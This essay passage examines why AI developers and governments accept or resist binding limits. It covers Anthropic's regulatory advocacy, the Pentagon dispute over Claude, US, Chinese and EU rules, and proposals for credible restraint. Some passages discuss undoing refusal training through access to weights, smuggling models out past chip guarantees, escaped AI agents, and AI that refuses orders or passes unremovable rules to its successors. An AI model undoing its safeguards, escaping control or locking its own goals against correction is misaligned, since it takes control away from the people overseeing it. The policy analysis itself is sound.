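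But companies can still decide which of their promises the law covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, while its Preparedness Framework sets out practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI gives an innocent reason for the separation, which is that the laws use their own definitions of catastrophic risk and of the relevant models. Even so, the separation lets a company keep its most ambitious promises in a document that is easier to weaken.

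In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei asked for much more than transparency. According to The Decoder's summary, he wants qualified third parties to test every frontier model for four dangers, including loss of control, and a government agency that can block or withdraw models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Mathur reports that Amodei went further in November and called for regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well, and for the law to limit how far AI may be used to improve AI.

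The simplest explanation for this, found in Anthropic's own policy, is that the law would bind competitors too. The company writes that third parties governing all relevant frontier developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. Anthropic was already asking governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans at the time of the Paris AI summit, a year before the February change, when its old pledge still stood, so it did not invent this position to excuse the change.

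Competitive advantage could explain the same behaviour. A law that slows every developer equally keeps the leader ahead, and one that requires heavy paperwork hurts small companies most. The Californian and New York laws reduce the burden on small companies by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though startups dispute that this spares them, according to Lawfare. A federal law could also replace stricter state ones. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which leaked in October, would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing".

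The leak led to an unusually direct argument about Anthropic's motives. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, listed conduct he thought inconsistent with the company's warnings, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, the dropped pledge and a remark that "you can’t do safety from second place". Amodei replied by listing choices that had hurt the company, including supporting SB 53, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Pentagon. He conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices hurt the company, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

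When AI developers support limits on themselves, concern for their reputation is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a company risks little by praising a law that is unlikely to pass. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed Trump's June executive order on frontier models, but we can infer little from this about which of them would accept a regulator's veto.

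The proposed limit on using AI to improve AI would be a better test, since Anthropic says that Claude already leads a quarter of that work. If the company still supports the limit once Congress has a bill that would bind it, competitive advantage becomes a less convincing explanation for its support, unless Anthropic is by then so far ahead that the limit would protect its lead. Even that law would mostly address accidents and the pace of development. A developer that wanted protection from a dominant competitor would also need a law on what the competitor's leaders may order their models to do, and none of the state laws that Anthropic has backed covers that.

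## Do governments limit AI tools that their opponents may inherit?

Governments write the rules for their own AI systems, and the next government inherits both. The United States should be a good place to look for the insurance motive, because the president's party lost the White House in 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024 (58%). If each presidential term is one period in the earlier two-party example, then at that rate restraint is worthwhile for any party that values a payoff one term away at least 56% as much as the same payoff now.

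The people who sign the rules may give less weight to the future than their party does. A second-term president can't win another election, so limiting the AI tools his successor inherits can protect only his policies, his allies and his own liberty.

### Federal rules before and after 2025

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set federal policy on AI. In March 2024, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), which told agencies to manage AI risks, especially to the public's rights and safety. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt minimum practices for systems that affected rights or safety, or else stop using those systems, according to JD Supra. An agency's leaders could make an exception if stopping would do more harm.

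Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that this did not cancel what agencies had done under the order. The memorandum issued under it therefore stayed in force for ten more weeks, until the new budget director replaced it on April 3 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025). The new memorandum has a single category of "high-impact" AI and keeps more of the old protections than its title suggests.

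| What an agency must do | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system and assess its effects before use | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review or an appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Look for discrimination and reduce it | Yes | No separate duty |
| Tell people when AI led to a decision against them | Yes | No |
| Let people choose a human instead, where practicable | Yes | No |
| Stop using a system that falls short | From December 2024 | From April 2026 |
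| Apply these rules to national security systems | No | No |

A party out of power might miss the duty to tell people about AI decisions more than any other duty. If a tax agency's AI picks a former minister for audit, the minister can still appeal, but probably won't without knowing that an AI was involved.

The protections that survived have simpler explanations than the insurance motive. A 2020 statute requires the budget office to guide agencies on their use of AI. Brookings also traces the new memoranda to two executive orders from Trump's first term, so his officials were partly keeping his own policy. In announcing the memoranda, the White House (2025) stressed efficiency and public trust.

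The timing of these limits fits the insurance motive better. Trump signed the second of those orders, on trustworthy AI in government, in December 2020, a month after losing the election. Biden's compliance deadline left his administration only 50 days under the full rules. Twelve days before the 2024 election, his administration also published limits on AI in national security, including a ban on tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. Each set of limits applied mostly to the next administration, much as the Sedition Act's expiry date did. An innocent explanation is that agencies need months to prepare and administrations finish a lot of paperwork near the end of their terms.

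If Biden's officials meant these limits as insurance against their successors, the protection was weak, because all the limits were executive documents that a successor could withdraw with a signature. The new administration also weakened some of the bodies that could check whether agencies followed the rules. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, and left it without a quorum. In March, the Department of Homeland Security cut most of the staff of its civil rights office.

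Military policy has since moved further from limits. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all of his department's contracts for AI services.

### Voters who mind less when their own side governs

Voters could make a government keep its limits, but only if they punished their own side for breaking them. Surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) is a rough test because it continued under presidents of both parties. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) reported that 56% of Americans considered tracking phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism in June 2013, soon after Edward Snowden leaked details of the agency's work. In a 2006 poll, 51% supported the NSA's surveillance at that time.

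Total support changed little because large, opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans mostly cancelled out. The World's *Majority of US citizens in favor of NSA phone tracking* (2013) reported that support among Democrats rose from 37% under George W. Bush to 64% under Barack Obama. Among Republicans, it fell from 75% to 52%.

The question's wording differed somewhat between the two polls. Hot Air's *Pew poll* (2013), a post on a conservative blog, notes that the 2006 question was about listening to calls "without court approval", while the 2013 question mentioned secret court orders. The milder 2013 wording could explain why Democrats became more tolerant, but not why Republicans became less tolerant.

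More recent surveys show a similar change in one party only. In 2019, under Trump, 63% of Republicans told Pew they were worried about how the government used people's data, and by 2023, under Biden, 77% did. Democrats' concern hardly changed. A change of president therefore doesn't always reverse both parties' views, and people may also have been reacting to events such as the pandemic.

Partisanship weakens voters' ability to restrain government surveillance, because the people who object most mostly vote against the government already. The government can lose votes only among its supporters and the undecided. In 2006, 61% of Democrats called the surveillance unacceptable, but in 2013, with their own party in office, at most 36% did. If one objector in ten changed sides, the government would lose at most 3.6% of its voters, compared with 6.1% if they objected at the 2006 rate. The smaller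 loss could still decide a close election.

One in ten may be too optimistic an estimate. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between invented candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions. Only a small fraction of voters put democratic principles ahead of party or policy, and strong partisans were especially reluctant to.

Politicians do not always support surveillance more when their own party holds the presidency. In July 2013, under a Democratic president, Pew Research Center (2013) found that 57% of Democrats in the public approved of the government's data collection, compared with 44% of Republicans. But when the House of Representatives voted that month on ending the bulk collection of phone records, its Democrats voted 111 to 83 for the limit, against the president's wishes, and its Republicans voted 134 to 94 against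 it. The proposal narrowly failed.

By April 2024 the parties had switched positions, although a Democrat was again president. Republicans voted 128 to 86 to require a warrant before officials searched foreign intelligence data for Americans' messages, while Democrats voted 126 to 84 against. The proposal failed on a tie. In between, investigators had monitored a former Trump campaign adviser under secret court orders, and their applications for those orders contained serious errors. Republicans may have valued the protection more after seeing someone on their own side need it. If so, politicians' support for limits as insurance may depend as much on remembering past abuse as on expecting to lose power.

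### A supplier's limits on the Pentagon

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a company was trying to limit the government, the reverse of the usual arrangement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

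In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. The Pentagon was pressing four leading developers, including Anthropic, to allow use of their tools for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an agency can buy location records that it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company, and an AI system could combine them with other data to profile almost anyone.

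Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", WFMD reported. If he was right about the law, Anthropic's limit would have forbidden nothing the department could legally do. The disagreement was therefore partly about who decides what is lawful, as in Davidson's example of the general with a friendly memorandum.

The department also had a practical objection. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. Few commanders would want to do that during a missile attack. Thayer, of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, defends the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down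 its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the military relies on.

On February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. The California court noted that his two threats contradicted each other, since labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk implied it was a danger to national security, while using the Defense Production Act would have implied it was essential. The day after Hegseth signed the formal supply chain designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

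The limits would have been fairly weak insurance. They existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude, so a future administration could have broken them secretly. They would have helped mainly if officials took the contract seriously or an insider reported a breach.

### Two courts and two statutes

Besides finding retaliation, the California court held in August that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and misused a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Hegseth had also barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though the law gave him no power to do so. The court accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

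In September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the DOW supply chain. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law the court applied covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the supplier need not be hostile. The majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company can't change a model after delivery. It also decided that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy.

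ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that only its conduct mattered. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

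For now, both rulings stand, so the department can keep Claude out of its contracts but cannot enforce the wider ban. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

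The administration's victory means that a Democratic president could use the same reading of the law in 2029 against a company whose models refuse tasks for conservative reasons. The administration evidently either thought the power was worth that risk or did not consider it.

### Did anyone argue from the next administration?

In the posts that started the ban, Trump and Hegseth both appealed to democratic authority, saying that the president, not a technology company, should direct the military. That principle would apply equally to a president they opposed, but neither mentioned one.

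Michael came closer to addressing this question when he explained why exceptions to Anthropic's rules would not work. He could not predict everything the military might need "for the next twenty years", he said in The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump’s War Department?*. Twenty years will include several administrations, probably of both parties. But Michael was considering future threats from abroad, for which a commander would want fewer limits, and did not consider who might be giving the orders.

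The government's critics in Congress also mostly discussed the present. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, warned that autonomous weapons were dangerous "particularly in the hands of this administration" (Office of Senator Edward Markey's *Letter to DoD on AI Vendor Intimidation*). Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, complained to Axios that the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing in public (*Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*, 2026). Four senators from both parties asked the two sides to keep negotiating.

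People outside government were more willing to talk about the future. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon* (2026), objected that a minister and a company boss were haggling over military AI with "no durable constraints". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* similarly complained that the terms would not outlast the next political change. The warning about "future administrations" also came from former officials.

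Politicians rarely tell voters that they expect to lose, so their silence is weak evidence about their motives. A Republican senator could support the Reed–Coons rules out of fear of the next president but defend them in public as good military practice. Still, if the insurance argument had much influence in Washington, someone in power would probably have found a tactful way to make it during such a long dispute.

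### China, where the ruling party does not expect to lose

China's Communist Party has governed since 1949 and holds no national election that it could lose. The insurance theory implies that the party should have little reason to limit the state's AI, although it may still want to limit companies' AI.

Chinese law roughly follows this prediction. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public. Providers must keep out content that threatens state power, and many must pass a security assessment. A company that seriously breaks the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover. The same law covers state bodies, but when one breaks it, the usual remedy is an order from its superiors and discipline for the officials responsible. State bodies also need not notify people about data collection if giving notice would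 impede their work.

Rules on facial recognition that took effect in June 2025 give people some protection from businesses. For example, a company may not make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. But the rules allow facial recognition cameras in public places where public security requires them, and the police have a large say in when they are required.

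The Chinese state sometimes restrains its own officials. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 people red, which stopped them from travelling. Most were customers of rural banks that had frozen their savings, and many had planned to protest. After a public outcry, the Communist Party punished five officials. Leaders who never expect to lose an election may still want to stop subordinates from misusing a tool, because abuse causes unrest and makes people less willing to use the tool. Such restraint protects people from local officials but not from the leadership.

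Individual leaders can also fall when the party is secure. Peng Zhen, once mayor of Beijing, lost his posts in 1966 and spent years in prison. After his return in 1979, he oversaw the drafting of the country's first criminal code. He may have learned from his experience what protections a purged official needs, as Republicans may have learned from the surveillance of the Trump campaign adviser. But the code did not stop the party from jailing its critics, so it offered officials who might be purged little protection.

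The comparison with the United States can't isolate the effect of elections, because the countries also differ in their courts, their press and almost every other relevant respect. Both American memoranda exempted national security systems too, so even governments that expect to lose office may leave their strongest tools out of the rules.

### The European Union's bans

The EU AI Act restricts governments more openly. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring by public bodies and companies, predicting that a person will commit a crime based only on profiling, and collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The law covers 27 countries, and no national government can repeal it alone. A party that loses an election therefore keeps its protection even if its successor has a large majority, so the Act protects it more reliably than an American memorandum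 would.

But the Act does not apply to AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that wants to watch its opponents may be tempted to call them a security threat.

The police also have exceptions that let them use live facial recognition in public places to find certain victims and missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or other imminent threat to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Their country must first pass a law that permits this, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. Looser rules apply when police record a crowd and identify people later.

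In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. The national governments wanted exceptions for the police, and they won most of them in negotiations that December. All of these governments faced elections they might lose, so they had a reason to want limits on their successors. But unlike the Parliament, they also commanded police forces. They seem to have cared more about using the tool now than about the risk that it would later be used against them.

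Hungary went further in March 2025, when its parliament banned events such as the Budapest Pride march and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Organisers and participants risked fines, and lawyers disputed whether the measure broke the EU's new ban. More than 100,000 people marched that June anyway, and the police later said they would not punish the participants. Viktor Orbán's government already had reason to fear defeat, yet it gave the police a new power that its opponents could inherit.

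## Can a leading state bind itself before it is far ahead?

A government that fears its successor can also make promises to other countries, which the successor could only break in public. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that even the strongest state may have a selfish reason to do this. He studied the settlements after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. Each time, the leading victor could dominate the weaker states, leave them to themselves or build institutions with them. Its power was near a peak and would probably fade, so it had reason to use some of that power to set up rules that would still favour it later. It accepted limits and gave the others a say, and in return they accepted its leadership.

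Ikenberry's strongest example is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to weaker allies through NATO and shared rules on trade and money. But another political scientist, Randall Schweller, objected that the Soviet threat explains American restraint better than the institutions do. The United States also dropped some limits when they worked against its interests. In August 1971, Richard Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, a central promise of the post-war monetary system, without consulting the allies. In 1985, while Nicaragua was suing the United States over its support for rebels, Ronald Reagan's government withdrew from the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Ikenberry can reply that NATO outlived the Soviet Union, which suggests that the threat was not the only thing holding it together.

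Ikenberry's bargain protects states from one another. Andrew Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) studies a bargain that protects people from their own governments. When European governments negotiated the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 and 1950, they disagreed about whether an international court should be able to overrule them and whether individuals should be able to complain about their own state. Moravcsik found that new democracies, such as Italy, mostly wanted binding enforcement, while established ones, such as Britain, mostly resisted it. He argues that politicians in new democracies feared that fascists or communists might govern next, and gave up some power to restrain them. This is a nearly pure case of the insurance motive. An international court also helps because a successor can't pack it alone.

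Governments' later behavior fits less well. The negotiators made the strongest provisions optional, and several new democracies were slow to accept them. France ratified the Convention only in 1974 and let individuals complain from 1981, whereas Sweden, an old democracy, had allowed complaints since 1952. A future dictator could also leave. The Convention did not prevent the army officers who seized power in Greece in 1967 from torturing prisoners, though it made the abuse more embarrassing. Their regime withdrew in 1969, after European investigators confirmed the torture.

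### Promises from a state that is growing stronger

Ikenberry's leading state makes its promises when it is at its peak. A state whose AI is about to make it much stronger has a harder task, because others have to believe that it will keep its word when it no longer needs their consent. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explain how doubt about such promises can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid.

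Suppose a rising state and its rival divide a payoff of 10 each year, and both value a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff today. Getting the full 10 every year forever is then worth 100. A war would destroy a fifth of that, leaving 80 for the winner. Today each side has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each. Next year, new AI will cut the rival's chance to 10%, and fighting will be worth only 8 to it. The rising state will then have no reason to leave its rival more than 8.

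If the rival waits, it can get at most the whole 10 this year and 90% of 8 later, or 17.2 in total, so it does better to attack now. Yet if the two states split everything equally forever, each would get 50 rather than the 40 it gets from war. The rising state would promise this today, but next year it would gain by breaking the promise, and the rival knows that. Better information would not prevent the war, because neither side has misunderstood the other.

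Peace is easier to keep when power shifts slowly. If the rival's chance fell from 50% to 10% over five years instead of one, the rising state could keep the peace by handing over almost everything in the first four years, and it would still come out ahead, with 60 rather than 40. Even if the fall took only one year, the rival would wait if a war destroyed more than about three-quarters of everything, so nuclear weapons may discourage preventive attacks. Historians often cite Germany in 1914, whose generals feared that Russia would be too strong for them by about 1917, though they disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war.

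### What would make restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what the United States could do if other countries feared that AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage. They are not sure such an advantage is possible. But a nuclear-armed rival that expected it might attack first, so they think reassurance could be in America's own interest. They use "trampling" for an attack on another country's survival, and "restraint" for a decision not to trample even when it would be easy. The United States could have a very large lead and still show restraint in this sense.

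They identify two obstacles to a believable promise. The first is that the balance of power can change. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial for a country that AI has made far richer, and a country that no longer needs allies may not care what they think. The second is that a state's "type", meaning what it wants, can also change. New people take office, and the same people may become more aggressive once domination is within reach. A president who expects to be replaced has more reason to accept limits, but foreign governments have less reason to trust that president's promise, because the next president might not keep it.

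States usually try to make promises believable by attaching costs to them. Patell and Guest borrow a classification with four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Losing its reputation after a public pledge |
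| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the payment if it keeps its promise | Assets in escrow |

A state can prove that it is determined to fight by accepting a sunk cost that a bluffing state would not accept. Patell and Guest show that a sunk cost can't prove restraint in the same way. In their model, the rival decides whether to start a preventive war without knowing whether the leading state is restrained or aggressive. Suppose that each side would lose 10 in the war, and that dominating the rival is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 110, because it avoids the war and also gets the chance to dominate. An aggressive state will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one will, and the same is true of instalment costs.

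A state can instead tie its hands by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise. If the penalty exceeds 100, even an aggressive state does better to keep the promise, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of state it faces. A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gains from it, and foreign governments may no longer be able to retaliate.

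Congress could make a first strike somewhat harder by requiring that it have a say beforehand, but the requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by autonomous systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Presidents can also limit notice of some covert actions to eight members of Congress, so other lawmakers who might have objected would not find out in time. Patell and Guest suggest closing these gaps and appointing officials with a record of caution, as part of a larger package because no single measure would be enough.

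In escrow, the leading state gives a third party something valuable, which the state forfeits if it attacks, so it risks losing property rather than reputation. Money is a poor choice because the state could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Patell and Guest prefer using AI chips located in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely during peacetime, and the host country could destroy them if the United States attacked.

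The escrow would still have to be large enough to deter a state from seeking domination. If AI raised the value of domination from 100 to 1,000, an escrow of 150 would no longer be enough. An aggressive state might also seize the chips while attacking its rival, although two simultaneous attacks are harder than one. Patell and Guest suggest that the escrow might need to last only a limited period after the breakthrough, which would give others time to catch up or negotiate.

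### Taking the attack off the table

A state could try to make an attack impossible rather than just discourage it. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee". The United States might build AI that lacks the abilities needed to trample other countries, such as designing radically new weapons. Or it might build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them to threaten another country's survival, even if the president orders it. Developers could begin by writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications. That would signal an intention but fall far short of a guarantee, because nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably.

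Even a sincere government would struggle to prove that it had done this. A rival would need to know that every known American system was safe and that no secret ones existed. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse, so a model that passed an inspection might be unsafe a month later. And a model that never worked with weapons could still make discoveries in physics or biology that human engineers used to build them.

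The guarantee would also have to carry over to the next generation of models. Each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee, but Patell and Guest warn that developers need to be able to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents. A rule that nobody could remove would be dangerous if it turned out to be bad or if someone malicious had chosen it.

Weapons might be easier to lock than general-purpose models. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that work only in defence. Such a weapon would have to detect whether an enemy had struck first, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false information. A lock that disables a missile when it enters another country's airspace needs only the missile's location. States already lock nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches, but those locks don't restrain the government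 that holds the codes. Locks would reassure a rival only if most of the arsenal had them and the rival was sure that no unlocked replacements were in production.

A more drastic idea is automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. Patell and Guest find a loose precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. When European governments used that mechanism in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the result. So a punishment designed to be automatic may still depend on states that don't want to impose it.

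### Limits built into AI chips

Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, so some researchers want to build the guarantees into this hardware. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describes a small processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could show other countries what the chip had done and enforce agreed rules on what the chip did next. A tamper-proof enclosure would protect the processor.

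Such chips could support two kinds of guarantee. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any country's AI from getting far ahead of the others', while a sovereignty guarantee would allow a lead but stop the leading state from using AI to threaten another country's survival. The leading state gives up less under a sovereignty guarantee, but compliance is probably harder to check, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what an AI system's work is for. Patell and Guest note that the difference is partly a matter of definition, because a state that verifiably can't use its AI for strategic purposes may not have a decisive advantage.

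The first problem is trust in the design. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, and a rival would worry about similar tricks in a chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor without the other noticing. As an illustration of the cost, they give a rise in overhead from 5% to 10%, which on $100 billion of chips would be a rise from $5 billion to $10 billion. A government that feared war might be willing to pay that.

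Production is harder to police. Inspectors would have to watch the factories, track the chips and take some of them apart. If they examined one finished chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. Training a forbidden model would require a large number of compromised chips, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. The same sampling would catch that device only 0.1% of the time. They expect intelligence agencies to look for cheats as well, as they do with nuclear weapons.

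Countries would also need to register the AI chips they already own, which lack the mechanism, and make sure nobody was secretly stockpiling them. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop. If a large lead can open up faster than that, states would have to agree on the chips well before anyone was sure they were needed.

### Why uncertainty may help

Patell and Guest are most pessimistic about a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it, but they consider this case unrealistic. A rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would want to use it against others. It might also expect to catch up later. For such a rival, restraint only has to make an attack look less likely, not impossible.

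Suppose again that a preventive war would do the rival 10 units of harm, and that being trampled would do it 50. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20%. If it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, it will wait as long as it thinks the United States is less than 80% likely to abuse that advantage. Fairly weak reassurance might be enough to persuade it of that. If the first two probabilities both rise to 90%, it will wait only if it thinks the chance of abuse is below about 25%, and diplomatic statements are unlikely to persuade it of that.

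This suggests a leading state should commit itself early, while others still doubt it will win. But the same doubts make an early commitment look unnecessary to the leading state. Uncertainty can also increase fear, since a rival that can't see inside American laboratories may assume the worst about them. Some measures could even add to that fear. Patell and Guest warn, for example, that new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince other countries that such weapons were close.

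### Why the likely winner may refuse

Ikenberry's leading state accepts limits because it expects to decline, so a state that expects AI to prevent its decline lacks that reason to accept them. Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* that President Trump told reporters "whoever wins SI wins" after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in November. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead".

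In the earlier two-party example, a party facing a one-time contest wanted limits only if its chance of winning was 70% or less. With the same payoffs, a state that is 85% sure of winning expects 7.9 without limits and 6.4 with them, so it refuses them. If refusing also carried a risk of a war that would leave it with −10, it would accept limits once that risk rose above about 8%. The case for binding a likely winner therefore depends mostly on whether it believes its rival might attack.

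American leaders seem to worry more about falling behind. A limit that China secretly ignored could give China the lead, and China's compliance would be hard to verify. Patell and Guest themselves say that the United States is very unlikely to accept the escrows and automatic punishments today, and that it isn't clear it should. They add that a government known to be able to bind itself might face demands for less reasonable commitments.

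China might have its own objections to a deal. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A country in that position may not want rules that would keep it behind. It might prefer a guarantee of sovereignty, which would protect it while it tries to catch up.

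### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments' talks are much more modest than these proposals. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations. Later that month, the leaders announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

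A warning channel addresses accidents. If an escaped AI agent from one country shut down a hospital in the other, a quick call might keep the second country from treating it as an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing those reports to each other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of November 17 did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

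Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. So far, the agreement is what Patell and Guest would call cheap talk, though they think even cheap talk can build the contacts that stronger promises would need.

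Trump also illustrated the type-shift problem. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that he told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". But Trump's term ends in January 2029. The contest over computing power continues, and Washington announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips days before the meeting.

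The next round of AI talks was due on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網. By early December, there seemed to be no public report that the talks had taken place. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Protecting states or protecting people

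Bessent has named possible topics for the talks, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Progress on either would benefit ordinary people. But both governments could keep every promise made so far and still use AI to watch their critics. A rule that a human must approve a military operation also doesn't stop that human from approving one that violates people's rights.

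Guarantees of sovereignty could even make some abuses harder to oppose. If American AI systems reliably respected other countries' sovereignty, they would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. But if developers had defined sovereignty broadly, the systems might also refuse to help that government's citizens get around its censorship. Patell and Guest aim only to prevent attacks on a country's survival, which leaves room for a narrower definition, though a foreign government would have strong reasons to argue for the broader one.

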